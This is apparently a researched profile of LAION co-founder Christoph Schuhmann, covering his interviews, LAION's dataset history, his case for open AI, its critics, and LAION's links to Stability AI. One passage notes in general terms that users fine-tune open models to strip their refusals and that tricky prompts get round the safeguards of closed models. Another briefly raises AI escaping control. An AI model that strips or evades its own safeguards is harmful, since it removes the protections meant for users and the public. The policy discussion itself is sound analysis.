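# Christoph Schuhmann's interviews and press profiles on open AI

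## Who Schuhmann is and where he has spoken

Christoph Schuhmann teaches physics and computer science at a school in Hamburg and is a co-founder of LAION (Large-scale AI Open Network), a German non-profit association and online community that builds AI datasets and models and gives them away. Its best-known dataset, LAION-5B, is a free list of over five billion links to images on the web, each with a text description. Researchers used a selection from it to train Stable Diffusion, the image generator that the company Stability AI released openly in August 2022. Since then, in podcasts, interviews and a widely reprinted profile, Schuhmann has argued for open AI, meaning AI whose models, code or data anyone may download and use. He regularly cites the company OpenAI as a counterexample.

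Schuhmann said in an interview on the website of MLcon, a machine-learning conference, that he had learned the subject in his spare time from reading and online courses. Some years earlier, he had made a documentary about schools where children learn without grades or a set curriculum, with money from small donors on Kickstarter. He then made tutorials on how to start such a school, and he says that work taught him how to set up a grassroots non-profit. He is also a trained actor, according to a Bloomberg profile that Gulf News reprinted.

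LAION's *Team* page gives the film's name, *Schools of Trust*, and lists Schuhmann as founder and "organizational lead". LAION does not pay him. Its scientific lead is Jenia Jitsev, who runs a machine-learning lab at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre. Schuhmann has done technical work too, including the small model that scored LAION's images for attractiveness, but in the interviews he speaks mainly as an organiser and advocate.

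### How LAION began

In January 2021 OpenAI presented DALL-E, a model that drew pictures from written descriptions, but did not release it. Schuhmann told MLcon that the model's quality shocked him. He went to several servers on Discord, a chat service, and asked what it would take to build an open version. Philip Wang, a programmer known for turning new papers into working code within days, had already written an open version of the DALL-E software. A few people had trained it on small datasets as a proof of concept, but they had no large dataset.

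Such a model needs image-text pairs, which are pictures with written descriptions. It learns very little from a single pair, since a caption like "red bicycle by a wall" doesn't indicate which part of the picture is the bicycle. Over very many pairs, the word "bicycle" keeps appearing with the same shape while everything around it changes. A generator needs billions of examples to handle rare objects, odd styles and unlikely combinations. The Gulf News profile compares the process to teaching someone a language with millions of flash cards.

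Images on the web often come with a short description, the "alt text", which makes them ready-made image-text pairs. Common Crawl, a non-profit, regularly copies much of the public web and gives the copy away. Schuhmann proposed downloading one gigabyte of it as a test and wrote a script that extracted image links with their alt texts. CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image, then filtered out the poor matches. No person had to look at the images, which is a large part of why a group of hobbyists could afford the method.

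Turning the test into a dataset was messier. Two more experienced programmers started an efficient version but didn't finish it because they were busy with GPT-J, an open language model. In the spring of 2021, Schuhmann wrote what he calls "spaghetti code" in Google Colab, a service that provides computing power through the browser. A volunteer, who later turned out to be fifteen, built a server that gave each Colab session a gigabyte to process. Around 50 sessions ran at once and saved their results to Google Drive, an arrangement Schuhmann remembers as a complete disaster.

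Within a few weeks, the group had collected 3 million image-text pairs, more than Conceptual Captions, a well-known Google dataset of 2019. That drew in people with spare virtual machines and graphics cards, and after three months the group had 413 million pairs. LAION released this collection as LAION-400M in August 2021. By Schuhmann's account, it was over 30 times larger than Google's later set of 12 million pairs. LAION-5B followed in March 2022.

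The date on which the chat group became an association later mattered legally. The photographer Robert Kneschke, who sued LAION over the use of a picture, argued that an association registered in February 2022 could not claim copyright exceptions for datasets it had built in 2021. According to heise online's *Stock photographer sues AI association LAION*, the founding meeting took place on 7 July 2021, and Schuhmann said formal problems had delayed the registration. According to the same article, anyone can trace LAION's origins and research aims back to the spring of 2021 through mostly public sources such as GitHub and Discord, so this part of the founding story does not rest on Schuhmann's memory alone.

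His motive is less clear. He told Bloomberg he had "instantly understood" that control by one, two or three companies would harm society. In the MLcon interview, he starts with his amazement at a technical feat and his wish to replicate it, and raises the worry about corporate power only later, in a general defence of open source. The two accounts are compatible, but he gave both about two years after the event, when LAION was already famous and he had a cause to defend.

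### The main appearances

Four appearances carry most of what Schuhmann has said in public at any length.

- *The Inside View*, Michaël Trazzi's podcast on AI and its risks, apparently recorded a conversation with him at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in late 2022 and published it in May 2023. It deals with open-source AI, misuse and existential risk.
- Schuhmann's *AI as a Superpower* (2023) is the MLcon interview, a question-and-answer piece by devmio, a platform for software developers. It covers LAION's history, its relationship with Stability AI, copyright law and the case for open source.
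- Bloomberg Law's *A High School Teacher’s Free Image Database Powers AI Unicorns* (2023) is the Bloomberg profile, dated 24 April 2023. The reporters, Marissa Newman and Aggi Cantrill, talked to Schuhmann in his living room and to several other people about the data.
- Altitude Accelerator's *The Rise and Fall… and RISE Of Sam Altman Has GRAVE Implications* is an episode of Tech Uncensored, a podcast hosted by Hessie Jones. She spoke to Schuhmann in late November 2023, about a week after OpenAI had dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. A Forbes article with nearly the same title accompanied it.

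MLcon published the devmio interview online on 21 June 2023, but Schuhmann gave it months earlier. He talks about ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022, and an editor's note places the conversation before LAION's petition for a public AI supercomputer of 29 March 2023, so the interview must have taken place between those dates. His suggestion near the end that politicians and donors might think about "a CERN for AI" was therefore an early version of the petition's idea, though a reader in June could take it for a plug for the petition.

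How much weight a statement can bear depends on the format. The interviews give Schuhmann room to build an argument over several paragraphs and keep his qualifications, but they put him under little pressure. The devmio interviewer raises one real objection, asking whether everyone should have unrestricted access to such technology, and moves on after his answer. Jones tells him she agrees with his call for governments to provide basic AI models. Bloomberg, by contrast, uses about eight short quotations from Schuhmann and also includes a European lawmaker, a researcher who has studied LAION's data critically, a machine-learning specialist at the company Hugging Face and the founder of Common Crawl.

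Press profiles can leave out qualifications that Schuhmann makes in interviews, for example on copyright. Bloomberg's reporters paraphrase him, without quoting him directly, as believing that anything freely available online is "fair game". His answer to devmio is narrower. He relies on an exception in EU law that lets non-profit research bodies download and analyse openly available material, and he adds that they must delete it once it is no longer needed for the research. He may well have put it more bluntly to Bloomberg, but the interview is better evidence of his own position on a disputed point. The profile is more useful for learning what other people held against him.

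Software produced the Tech Uncensored transcript, and apparently nobody corrected it. "OpenAI" appears as "open my eye", LAION as "Lyon", and "doomers" (people who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe) as "tumors". Schuhmann's general argument is still clear, but the exact wording is often wrong, so a quotation that depends on a single word is unsafe. Plain figures are more reliable, such as his statement to Jones that LAION's Discord server had more than 20,000 nominal members and perhaps one or two hundred regular contributors.

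All four conversations took place before 20 December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected child abuse images. Anything he says in them about the safety of the data therefore predates that finding.

### The Bloomberg portrait

Of the four, the Bloomberg profile did the most to establish Schuhmann's public image. It opens at a suburban house outside Hamburg, where the word "LAION" pencilled on the mailbox is the only sign that the owner is behind a data project central to the AI boom. The contrast between the small house and the huge industry recurs throughout the profile. A photograph caption in the Malaysian reprint, The Star's *The future of AI relies on a high school teacher’s free database* (2023), places him outside a school.

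Schuhmann told Jones that the formal non-profit is little more than a mailbox and a small bank account, and he told devmio that the association "doesn't actually do anything". The work happens on Discord and on other people's computers.

Reporters' portrayal of Schuhmann as a modest schoolteacher up against Big Tech comes partly from Schuhmann himself. "I'm still a high school teacher", he told Bloomberg while explaining why he had turned down job offers, and he brought up his profession again when Jones asked about LAION's place on a Fortune list of leading AI companies. He also described LAION to Bloomberg as a "small research boat" riding on a technological tsunami.

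The sentence "He just wants to set the data free" is the reporters' wording. It directly follows a paragraph on lawsuits, violent and sexualised images, and bias, and the remark that these are not Schuhmann's concerns, so it makes him sound indifferent. The rest of the article only partly supports that impression. According to the article, he had not reviewed the data in great depth, but he consulted lawyers, ran an automated filter for illegal content before assembling the data, and promised to remove links to child nudity if notified. It would be fairer to say that he thought openness was worth the trouble it caused, a debatable position. The Bloomberg article ends with his warning that heavy regulation would leave the field to a few big corporations.

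The article ran under two headlines. Bloomberg's "Powers AI Unicorns" (unicorns are start-ups worth more than a billion dollars) draws attention to who was making money from free data. The Star's headline, that the future of AI relies on one teacher's database, goes well beyond the article. The profile shows that LAION's data mattered a great deal to image generators, but it offers no comparable evidence for chatbots, which were driving much of the excitement in the spring of 2023. The Japan Times (2023) carried the profile on the day it appeared, and deeplearning.ai retold it in *LAION Roars* as a story about "a cadre of outsiders".

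Both headlines also credit the database to one man, though LAION's team page lists 21 people, among them professors at Stanford, Montréal and Tokyo. *Artificial intelligence for all* (2023) introduces LAION through Jitsev and his colleague Mehdi Cherti, two specialists in large-scale machine learning who trained models on the JUWELS supercomputer. The German research association Helmholtz, to which Jülich belongs, published this interview the same month, on 6 April. It describes LAION as an international research network with access to a national machine. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who saw only one would learn little about the other side of LAION.

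### The German press and the later record

German coverage of LAION has mostly been about the organisation. LAION's *Press* page lists 31 items, and only Bloomberg's title singles out a member. The IT news site Golem and the science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* each published an "Interview mit LAION". The page lists *Süddeutsche Zeitung* under public research infrastructure, the television news programme *tagesschau* under training data and privacy, and the ARD culture magazine *ttt* under the question of whether Europe is falling behind. The only *Der Spiegel* item is the contents page of issue 10/2023.

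*Der Spiegel*'s data feature on LAION-5B focuses on the dataset itself. According to the Information is Beautiful Awards' summary, *How the worldview of artificial intelligence is created*, the feature compares AI to a child learning to draw from a huge and imperfect library, then breaks down the data by source and language. Art and entertainment sites supply 15% of the data, e-commerce platforms supply 13%, and nearly 40% is in English. Hahn's *Open-source AI*, published by heise, likewise focuses on LAION, treating the supercomputer petition as its answer to the open letter that had called for a pause in AI development.

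From 2024 on, Schuhmann appears more briefly. TechCrunch's *This German nonprofit is building an open voice assistant* (2024) covered BUD-E, LAION's attempt at a free and more natural-sounding voice assistant, but quoted Wieland Brendel of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen and Robert Kaczmarczyk, another LAION co-founder, instead of Schuhmann. A notice from the German research centre L3S on EmoNet, a project for recognising emotions in faces and voices, quoted Schuhmann as chairman of LAION. He thanked a partner library for help with evaluation and hoped for more empathetic AI research that is open, safe and usable by everyone. The Decoder's *LAION and Intel introduce tools that help AI gauge the intensity* reported on the same models without quoting him.

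His profession seems to have influenced the later projects. Intel's *Introducing BUD-E 1.0* describes a school version of the assistant that lets teachers search all of Hamburg's public school curricula. In the devmio interview, he had called an open AI tutor a project close to his heart. A hundred teachers would write step-by-step explanations, and a chatbot trained on them would reach children who have an old phone but no school. The Hamburg search tool is a much smaller project, but it also applies AI to education.

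He remains active in research. *LAION Big Video Dataset* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina et al., 2026) lists him among its twelve authors. The team gathered 1.3 billion video links from Common Crawl, the same source he had proposed on Discord in 2021. German press coverage, meanwhile, has shifted to the courts. On 3 September 2026, heise online asked in *KI-Bildgeneratoren* (2026) whether LAION may use copyrighted photographs at all, and tagged the article "Federal Court of Justice".

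## His case for open AI and the objections to it

Schuhmann's argument starts from a fear he voiced in the Gulf News profile, that one, two or three companies would control AI. In the MLcon interview he says that if the whole world relied on tools like ChatGPT and only OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and a few others ran them, those companies could cut anyone off at any time. He imagines a company refusing a task it finds unethical, or permanently banning a customer because a request might compete with a Microsoft product.

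Later in 2023, on Altitude Accelerator's podcast, he called this centralisation the big danger of the moment. If there were only five or six providers, he argued, everybody's data would go to them and privacy would depend on their goodwill. The public would also have to trust that a company's own safety team was better than all the safety experts in the scientific community combined.

He expected Sam Altman's return to OpenAI that November to change little, except that the company's leaders would weigh their words more carefully, like politicians. In his view, the non-profit board had lost its real power when OpenAI agreed to give Microsoft its research results, because from then on everyone could move to Microsoft.

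Many safety researchers share this worry about power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that some models could concentrate a great deal of power if their developers kept them closed. It also warns that others could enable acute misuse if released as open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. The disagreement is mostly about whether releasing models openly is a good remedy, and for which models.

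### Superpowers for everyone

To explain his view, Schuhmann asked the devmio interviewer to replace "AI" with "superpowers" in the claim that AI should be open to the public. He imagined a world in which only a handful of companies, and perhaps the Chinese and American governments, could decide what to do with superpowers. He assumes for the sake of argument that governments want the best for their citizens, but he doubts that Microsoft does, since it may simply want to sell its products.

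Schuhmann thinks most people are fairly nice, though no angels, and that those with bad intentions are clearly a minority. A pessimist, he says, might expect 10, 20 or 30 percent of people to do terrible things with superpowers, and would want the state to control those powers. He argues that if everyone had them, everyone could also act against destructive behaviour and limit the damage. People would also use them for art, music, games and more productive companies. He concedes that AI is not literally a superpower, but thinks it comes close enough as software takes over more of daily life.

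Schuhmann similarly substitutes one term for another in his undated slides, *Democratizing AI through community organizing*. He defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems, then asks the audience to imagine a future in which large companies and nation states mostly control that ability. He argues that most people want reliable laws and flourishing companies, but also want to keep control over their own ability to solve problems.

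Both swaps usefully turn a dry question about software licences into one about who should hold a general capability, but they also push the listener towards an answer. Replacing "AI" with "weapons" would get the opposite reaction from most audiences. In *Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI*, an interview for the news site Sifted, Smith (2023) raised much the same objection, asking whether Schuhmann's plan was like fighting gun violence with more guns. Schuhmann replied that weapons are tools designed to cause damage, whereas AI models are "more like a magic wand". His reply addresses what AI is for, but a tool that can do almost anything can also be used to cause damage.

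The analogy also treats AI as one thing. Elizabeth Seger, who led a large report on the risks and benefits of sharing models and discussed it on Filan's podcast (2023), told the Carnegie Council that the term covers far too many technologies, from narrow systems that are cheap to build and pose very little risk to foundation models (large general-purpose models) that cost billions. LAION's open version of CLIP is much closer to the low-risk end, and a good argument for releasing it does not necessarily apply to the most capable model in the world.

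On Tech Uncensored, Schuhmann also said he wants each person to have an assistant that runs on their own hardware and follows their own values rather than those of OpenAI's safety staff. He said a company's assistant might make its user kinder while quietly steering them towards Amazon products. In his view, a local assistant would have no such hidden aim, and could tell someone absorbed in a virtual world to spend time with their child. He thinks access to such an assistant should be a human right.

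Schuhmann's proposal is attractive, and his complaint about hidden commercial aims is serious. But an assistant that follows its user's values will also follow a fraudster's, so the freedom he wants for ordinary users is technically the same freedom that worries people who study misuse.

### Human nature and resilience

Schuhmann told Jones that the whole dispute stems from beliefs about human nature. People who think mistakes usually do more harm than good will put control first to avoid them, which he believes ultimately leads to a surveillance state. People who see most mistakes as useful feedback, and most other people as decent, will want to help everyone pursue their own aims. He counts himself among these optimists and says that critics in the AI safety movement call him naive.

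Schuhmann cites Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who left Google in 2023 and began warning about AI, as his example of the controlling attitude. Schuhmann recalled a lecture in which Hinton wanted people who pass off generated content as real to be punished like people who use counterfeit money. Schuhmann objected that many of the culprits would be school students playing pranks, and that catching them would take an internet police force. He thinks someone who fakes a voice with AI to steal money should get the same punishment as someone who commits the same fraud without AI.

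This is the basis of his case for resilience. He argues that the risks people can foresee now will not be next year's risks, so writing rules around them is a flawed approach. He would rather give capable tools to researchers, students and housewives so that they can deal with whatever risks arise.

Someone can share his view of human nature and still reject the conclusion. If ten million people have a powerful model and only one in a million wants to use it to kill on a large scale, that is still ten people. The decency of the others helps only if they can stop those ten, which depends on the kind of attack. A software firm can write one patch and send it to every customer overnight, but a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months to develop, make and distribute, while the pathogen spreads by itself.

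Schuhmann cites computer viruses as a precedent. He reminded Smith of the alarmist warnings of the 1990s and said that viruses have not swamped us because most internet users have a strong interest in keeping the internet safe. The worst predictions did fail, but much of the defence came from companies that could push updates to millions of machines at once, which is a fairly centralised arrangement. The precedent also applies poorly to fake sexual images of real people, since the victim gains nothing from owning an image generator too.

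The TWIML AI podcast episode *Assessing the Risks of Open AI Models with Sayash Kapoor* covers two cases, intimate images made with open image generators and the fear that open language models could help someone make a biological weapon. Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, and his co-authors ask how much danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and older tools. This is a better defence of openness than an appeal to human nature, because evidence can settle it case by case. The evidence can also count against openness, and the episode describes the intimate images as a growing problem.

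According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the misuse risk from the largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced actors, because running and adapting such models takes a lot of hardware and expertise. These requirements currently keep some lone attackers from using the best open models, but they also exclude the teachers and students who, in Schuhmann's argument, are supposed to hold such attackers in check.

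His argument from human nature is also weak against the risk of an AI escaping its users' control, since their good intentions would then make no difference. Smith reports that Schuhmann worries less about an AI "breaking out" than about workplace disruption and about inequality if big companies dominate. He warned Smith, though, that within a decade AI might control two-legged robots such as Boston Dynamics' Atlas. His answer to that prospect, too, was to help citizens, researchers and companies keep pace.

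### Release before the leak

When the devmio interviewer asked whether everyone should have unrestricted access, Schuhmann agreed that using image generators to make fakes or violate copyright is wrong. But he argued that releasing early, imperfect models openly gives everyone time to adjust. If only Microsoft, Google and a few other laboratories had such tools, he said, they would perfect them in private. Then the models would leak or somebody would copy them, and society would face the finished technology unprepared. University laboratories would have had no chance to study the code and find the problems.

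The argument depends on the technology arriving in any case, and he offered two forecasts in support. The first was that ChatGPT would be much better in three to four years. That has come true by a wide margin, as OpenAI's models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though few people in early 2023 would have doubted it. His second, bolder forecast was that in "probably a lot less than five years" people would be able to generate almost any image they could describe, so realistic that the naked eye could not tell it from a photograph. This looks right for portraits and everyday scenes, and ahead of his outer limit of early 2028. "Almost any image" is a harder standard to meet, because generators can still make mistakes in crowded or very precisely specified scenes.

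He has also been largely right about copying. The November 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones and found that the gap had shrunk. Osborne (2025), in *Charting a path forward for global collaboration in open source AI*, counted almost two million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. So keeping one model closed may delay wide access to similar abilities by less than a year.

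Still, open models catch up partly because developers keep choosing to release them, so their progress can't show that each release was inevitable. Even a delay of a few months can matter a lot if defenders use it to fix vulnerable software or prepare medical supplies.

Developers also can't take back an open release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that a developer who finds a hazard in a closed model can patch or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded an open model's weights, the developer can do neither, and can't see how they use the model. Users can also fine-tune an open model, which means training it further on their own examples, until it no longer refuses harmful requests. People have already made thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled in this way. Tricky prompts can get round the safeguards of closed models too,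 but fine-tuning is more powerful.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly agrees with Schuhmann about people: it notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. It is concerned about the few who are highly motivated. They can also study an open model to find weaknesses that similar closed models share. This complicates his claim that open access helps the defence, because attackers learn from the same material.

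The 2025 update found that developers of closed models often adopt safety techniques first worked out on open ones, which is roughly the benefit Schuhmann promised. One promising method is to leave dangerous topics out of the training data, so that fine-tuning can restore less. But the same update calls the protections for open-weight models immature overall. The Singapore Consensus adds that developers rarely test how much harm an open model could do after hostile fine-tuning, and that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously, so neither side has a reliable measurement of the risk from the most capable models.

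Schuhmann has himself accepted that some AI research should be done in secure facilities. In *PETITION FOR KEEPING UP THE PROGRESS TEMPO ON AI RESEARCH*, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) proposed safety laboratories with security levels like those of biological laboratories. Renowned experts would do high-risk work there under rules set by democratic institutions, and would share the results with the public. The proposal is sensible but hard to reconcile with superpowers for everyone. If a model is dangerous enough to need a high-security laboratory, publishing its weights would defeat the purpose of the security.

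### Delay, rivals and regulation

Schuhmann believes that caution can also harm people. He told Jones that if AI could help find a cure for cancer three years sooner, the people who die in those three years are victims of the delay. He made a similar argument to Smith, weighing a cure within five years against a 0.001% chance of causing a disaster.

If the worst disaster killed all eight billion people alive, a 0.001% chance of it would amount to 80,000 expected deaths, while cancer kills about ten million people a year. On his figures, release is clearly the better choice, but that result depends on the percentage. With five years of cancer deaths at stake, about 50 million, the expected harm exceeds the benefit once the risk passes roughly 0.6%, and anyone who also counts future generations would set the limit far lower. Schuhmann told Smith that he could not decide such a question alone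 and that "there has to be a democratic process", though that process would have little left to decide if a developer had already published the weights.

The cancer example is also a better argument for speed than for openness, since a company could find the cure with a model it never released. Schuhmann would probably reply that price matters, since he told Jones that he wants every teacher and supermarket cashier to share in longer, healthier lives, and doesn't want expensive treatments that only billionaires can buy.

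He opposes a pause just as firmly. He told Jones that if the United States, Germany and the rest of the EU banned AI research, China and Russia would carry on, and he doesn't want them to lead. The petition calls slowing down "understandable but untenable", because companies and states would continue in secret while public researchers lost the means to check them. According to The Decoder's *LAION urges open AI models with continued rapid innovation*, the petition was aiming for 10,000 signatures. The Decoder later reported that it collected 3,627.

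This argument works well against a country stopping alone. It applies much less to a pause that rivals agree to and can verify, and Schuhmann treats it as obvious that any such deal would fail, without discussing how one might work. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, discussed the possibility of an international agreement on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He also sees a danger in concentrated power, so a person can hold that fear and still favour a halt. The Singapore Consensus calls the risks of open-weight models an "area of mutual interest" because the models cross borders easily.

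That same ease creates a problem for Schuhmann, because Chinese and Russian laboratories can download the West's best models the day they are published. If it matters that China and Russia don't lead, publishing those models is an odd policy. Wanting a Western lead conflicts with wanting everyone to have the technology. When he told Jones that governments everywhere should provide basic models, he included China and said he didn't care.

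He is less opposed to regulation than his remarks about pausing suggest. He told devmio that he didn't want high-risk uses such as facial recognition to go unregulated. But he feared that the EU's AI Act, then still in draft, would class general-purpose systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, which would overwhelm volunteers with checklists and leave only big technology companies able to comply. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, took a similar position in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He supported regulating high-risk applications and requiring disclosure, but opposed rushing to regulate the technology itself.

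The law turned out milder than Schuhmann feared. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 gives developers of general-purpose models a separate set of duties rather than treating the models as high-risk in themselves. It also exempts free, open models from some of the paperwork, unless they pose a systemic risk. Lobbying may have helped. LAION's *TOWARDS A TRANSPARENT AI FUTURE* called for fewer regulatory hurdles for open-source AI in Europe. Its list of names includes Hessie Jones, which partly explains why her interview with Schuhmann later that year was so friendly.

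### A CERN for AI

Schuhmann proposes a publicly funded supercomputer for open research, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He told devmio that anyone, including companies and universities, could use it on two conditions. Knowledgeable people, some from the open-source community, would have to review each project, and users would have to release all papers, models and datasets under a fully open licence. Companies could keep their commercially sensitive fine-tuning on their own computers.

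By the time he spoke to Smith in April 2023, the plan included a governing board. Politicians and scientists would elect AI professors, open-source researchers and people from mid-sized businesses to it "without years of bureaucracy". The board would decide quickly who got computing time, provided applicants passed "basic security checks". In November he told Jones that he wanted several such institutions, in the United States, the EU and perhaps India, each supplying foundation models as a national service. He blamed the public for not pushing governments to do this, and said that OpenAI and Microsoft were only doing what made sense for them.

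His price estimate also rose. He told devmio that a billion euros could "probably" build a great machine. He told Smith $1 billion to $5 billion, which Smith compared with a US defence budget of over $800 billion and a €300 million quantum technology fund in Bavaria. The slides include a request to the EU for 100,000 GPUs, at about $5 billion, and compare the service to roads, electricity and water. That works out at $50,000 per GPU, presumably including buildings and networking. At that rate, a billion euros would buy a little over 20,000 GPUs, about a fifth of the number requested. None of the three figures comes with an estimate for electricity, staff or replacing ageing chips.

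## LAION's independence and its ties to Stability AI

When Schuhmann asked for a public supercomputer, LAION was working on borrowed machines. The best-known lender was Stability AI, and some critics concluded that LAION was in effect the company's data department. Schuhmann denies this, and he bases his denial largely on the order of events.

### A stranger on Discord

LAION received outside support before it had any from Stability AI. Schuhmann told MLcon that Hugging Face emailed him less than an hour after LAION announced LAION-400M. He also wrote on Discord that $5,000 would probably be enough to make a billion image-text pairs, and somebody offered to pay. The donor had his own text-to-image start-up and later became chief engineer at Midjourney, now a competitor of Stability AI.

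By the end of 2021 the group had finished just under 70 percent of LAION-5B. Then Emad Mostaque appeared on the server and introduced himself as a former investment banker or hedge fund manager. He said he wanted to create a start-up like OpenAI, but really open-source, and he offered LAION the use of GPUs in Amazon's cloud. Schuhmann didn't quite believe him. According to Gulf News, Mostaque attached no conditions to the offer, and the team took him for a kook. About four weeks later they got access to GPUs that would normally have cost $9,000 or $10,000.

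Mostaque had an interest in helping LAION finish its dataset, since he wanted to train his own product on it. He didn't need to set conditions, because LAION was going to publish the dataset anyway.

Schuhmann told MLcon that LAION-5B was "almost finished" when Stability AI arrived, which is a stretch, since by his own figure 30 percent of the dataset was still missing. That is about 1.75 billion of its 5.85 billion pairs, more than four times the size of LAION-400M. At his rate of $5,000 per billion, those pairs would have cost a little under $9,000, close to the value of Mostaque's GPU time. Both figures are rough, and the match may be luck. If they are about right, Mostaque's help was enough to finish the dataset, but LAION could probably have found the money elsewhere.

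### From LAION-Aesthetics to Stable Diffusion

Stability AI was much more closely involved in LAION's next dataset, LAION-Aesthetics. Schuhmann had a small model that rated the attractiveness of images from one to ten. It worked from CLIP embeddings, the lists of numbers CLIP converts images into, and could run on an ordinary processor. He tried it on a few hundred thousand images, thought the high-scoring ones looked really good, and then ran it on 2.3 billion embeddings to produce the dataset.

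In May 2022 Mostaque told Schuhmann that he wanted to give computing time to Robin Rombach, a student in Heidelberg who had helped develop latent diffusion, the technique behind Stable Diffusion. This put Schuhmann in touch with Rombach, and he sent Rombach LAION-Aesthetics. Schuhmann compares the dataset to a huge Excel spreadsheet, with a link, a description and several scores for each image, including ones for whether it contained a watermark or smut. Rombach's team trained the first prototype of Stable Diffusion on it. The name came from Stability AI, and the model then moved to the company. Schuhmann told devmio that Stable Diffusion wasn't LAION's model, though LAION's data had made it easier to develop and train.

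Schuhmann says Stability AI supported LAION-Aesthetics as it had supported LAION-5B, and the company's founder also paid for the computing time and prompted the introduction. Nothing in this account suggests that the company ordered the dataset. Rombach's team had the data early. When Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion in August 2022, it described LAION-Aesthetics as a subset that LAION would release soon. Researchers often share unfinished data with colleagues, and this may have been just that, but these colleagues were building what became Stability AI's flagship product.

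### The satellite charge

Schuhmann told MLcon that LAION is not "a satellite organisation of Stability AI", rejecting a claim made by some critics of AI art. He points to the timing and to the fact that he takes no pay from LAION. He told Bloomberg that he had turned down job offers from all kinds of companies to keep the project independent. The association amounts to a mailbox and a bank account, so there is little for a company to take over. He also names other backers, chiefly Hugging Face and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre.

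Schuhmann didn't name the companies whose offers he says he refused. If one takes his word for it, the refusals are good evidence of his own independence, but they show less about LAION's. Gulf News reported that Stability AI hired two LAION researchers, and a volunteer group depends heavily on a few skilled people. The mailbox argument can also count against LAION's independence, because an association with almost no staff or money of its own has little to fall back on if a large supporter wants something.

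Stability AI became a large supporter. By the time of the devmio interview, its cluster had grown from 4,000 GPUs to 5,600, and members approved by LAION's core team could use any that were idle. This time was "preemptable", meaning the company could take a GPU back whenever it needed one. One percent of the cluster would provide about 40,000 GPU hours in a month. Even at a dollar an hour, a low price for such chips then, those hours would be worth about four times Mostaque's first gift.

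A doctoral student used the cluster to train CLIP-ViT-G, which Schuhmann presented as one of LAION's proudest results. The model scored above 80 percent on a standard test of labelling images without training on that task. He added that Stable Diffusion and many other systems use LAION's CLIP models to process their text prompts. Stability AI's spare GPUs were therefore helping to produce free components of the kind its own product needed. By April 2023 the company was seeking a $4 billion valuation, which the Bloomberg reporters credited largely to data from LAION, whose volunteers had worked unpaid.

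In the autumn of 2022, the American technologist and blogger Andy Baio had already described the arrangement in *AI Data Laundering* as an "academic-to-commercial pipeline", in which researchers take in vast amounts of material, process it and often relicense it as open source for commercial use. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2022) highlighted his main argument, that companies can avoid accountability and perhaps lawsuits by leaving the collecting and training to non-commercial bodies. He thought it was unclear whether training on copyrighted works was infringement, but that infringement would be harder to prove when the work had taken place in a non-commercial setting.

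In these interviews, Schuhmann comes closest to a reply with his remark about satellites, but he answers only part of the charge. He deals well with the suggestion that a company set LAION up to do its scraping. However, Baio's pipeline works just as well if nobody planned it. A group of idealists can publish a dataset for their own reasons, and a company can still avoid the cost and some of the legal risk of making one.

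### What the records add

When the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION in 2023, its lawyers had to describe its backers to the Hamburg Regional Court. Their account appears in the judgment, LG Hamburg (2024). The published text leaves the company names blank, but it describes a firm that supplied computing power early on and whose founder had said in an interview that it financed the dataset. These details fit Stability AI. Accounts of its support for LAION differ quite a lot.

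| Account | What the company or its founder gave |
|---|---|
| Schuhmann to MLcon | Cloud GPUs from about the end of 2021, later idle time on a large cluster, and some money |
| Bloomberg profile in Gulf News | GPU access worth $9,000 or $10,000 |
| *LAION Roars* | A donation of $9,000 to $10,000 towards server fees |
| LAION's lawyers in LG Hamburg | Computing resources in the founding phase, but no money |
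| Kneschke's side in LG Hamburg | Finance for the dataset, and its own employees in relevant posts at LAION |

*LAION Roars* probably described borrowed GPU time as a donation by accident when retelling the Bloomberg profile. The difference between Schuhmann's account and that of LAION's lawyers is harder to explain. He told MLcon that the association had received a bit of money from a few companies, "primarily Hugging Face, but also StabilityAI", though most of the support was cloud computing. LAION's lawyers told the court that Stability AI had given no money and that there had been no further cooperation with it.

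The second statement is also hard to reconcile with the cluster, or with Falling Walls' profile of LAION, *Breaking the Wall to Democratised AI*, which lists Stability AI as a significant collaborator. The lawyers may have meant only LAION-5B, the dataset at issue in the case. That would explain the remark about cooperation, but it would explain the remark about money only if the payments Schuhmann mentioned were unrelated to that dataset.

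Accounts also differ on when Stability AI was founded. Bloomberg's reporters wrote that Mostaque launched it in 2022, while *LAION Roars* gives 2020 as its founding year. British company records date Stability AI Ltd to 2019. Schuhmann remembers that Mostaque still wanted to create a start-up at the end of 2021. These accounts can all be true if the company was registered well before it did anything the public noticed, and Schuhmann's order of events doesn't depend on the registration date.

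The records support Schuhmann's account of who started the project, and some of the best evidence comes from his opponent, Kneschke. Kneschke's lawyers produced a chat message of 28 September 2021 in which a LAION co-founder urged the others to hurry with the dataset because they had received $5,000, apparently from the engineer who later worked at Midjourney. The group was therefore already building its next dataset with someone else's money before Mostaque arrived, by Schuhmann's account. According to Kneschke's side, the message also proposed giving the donor the data even if the public couldn't have it yet, which is awkward for LAION.

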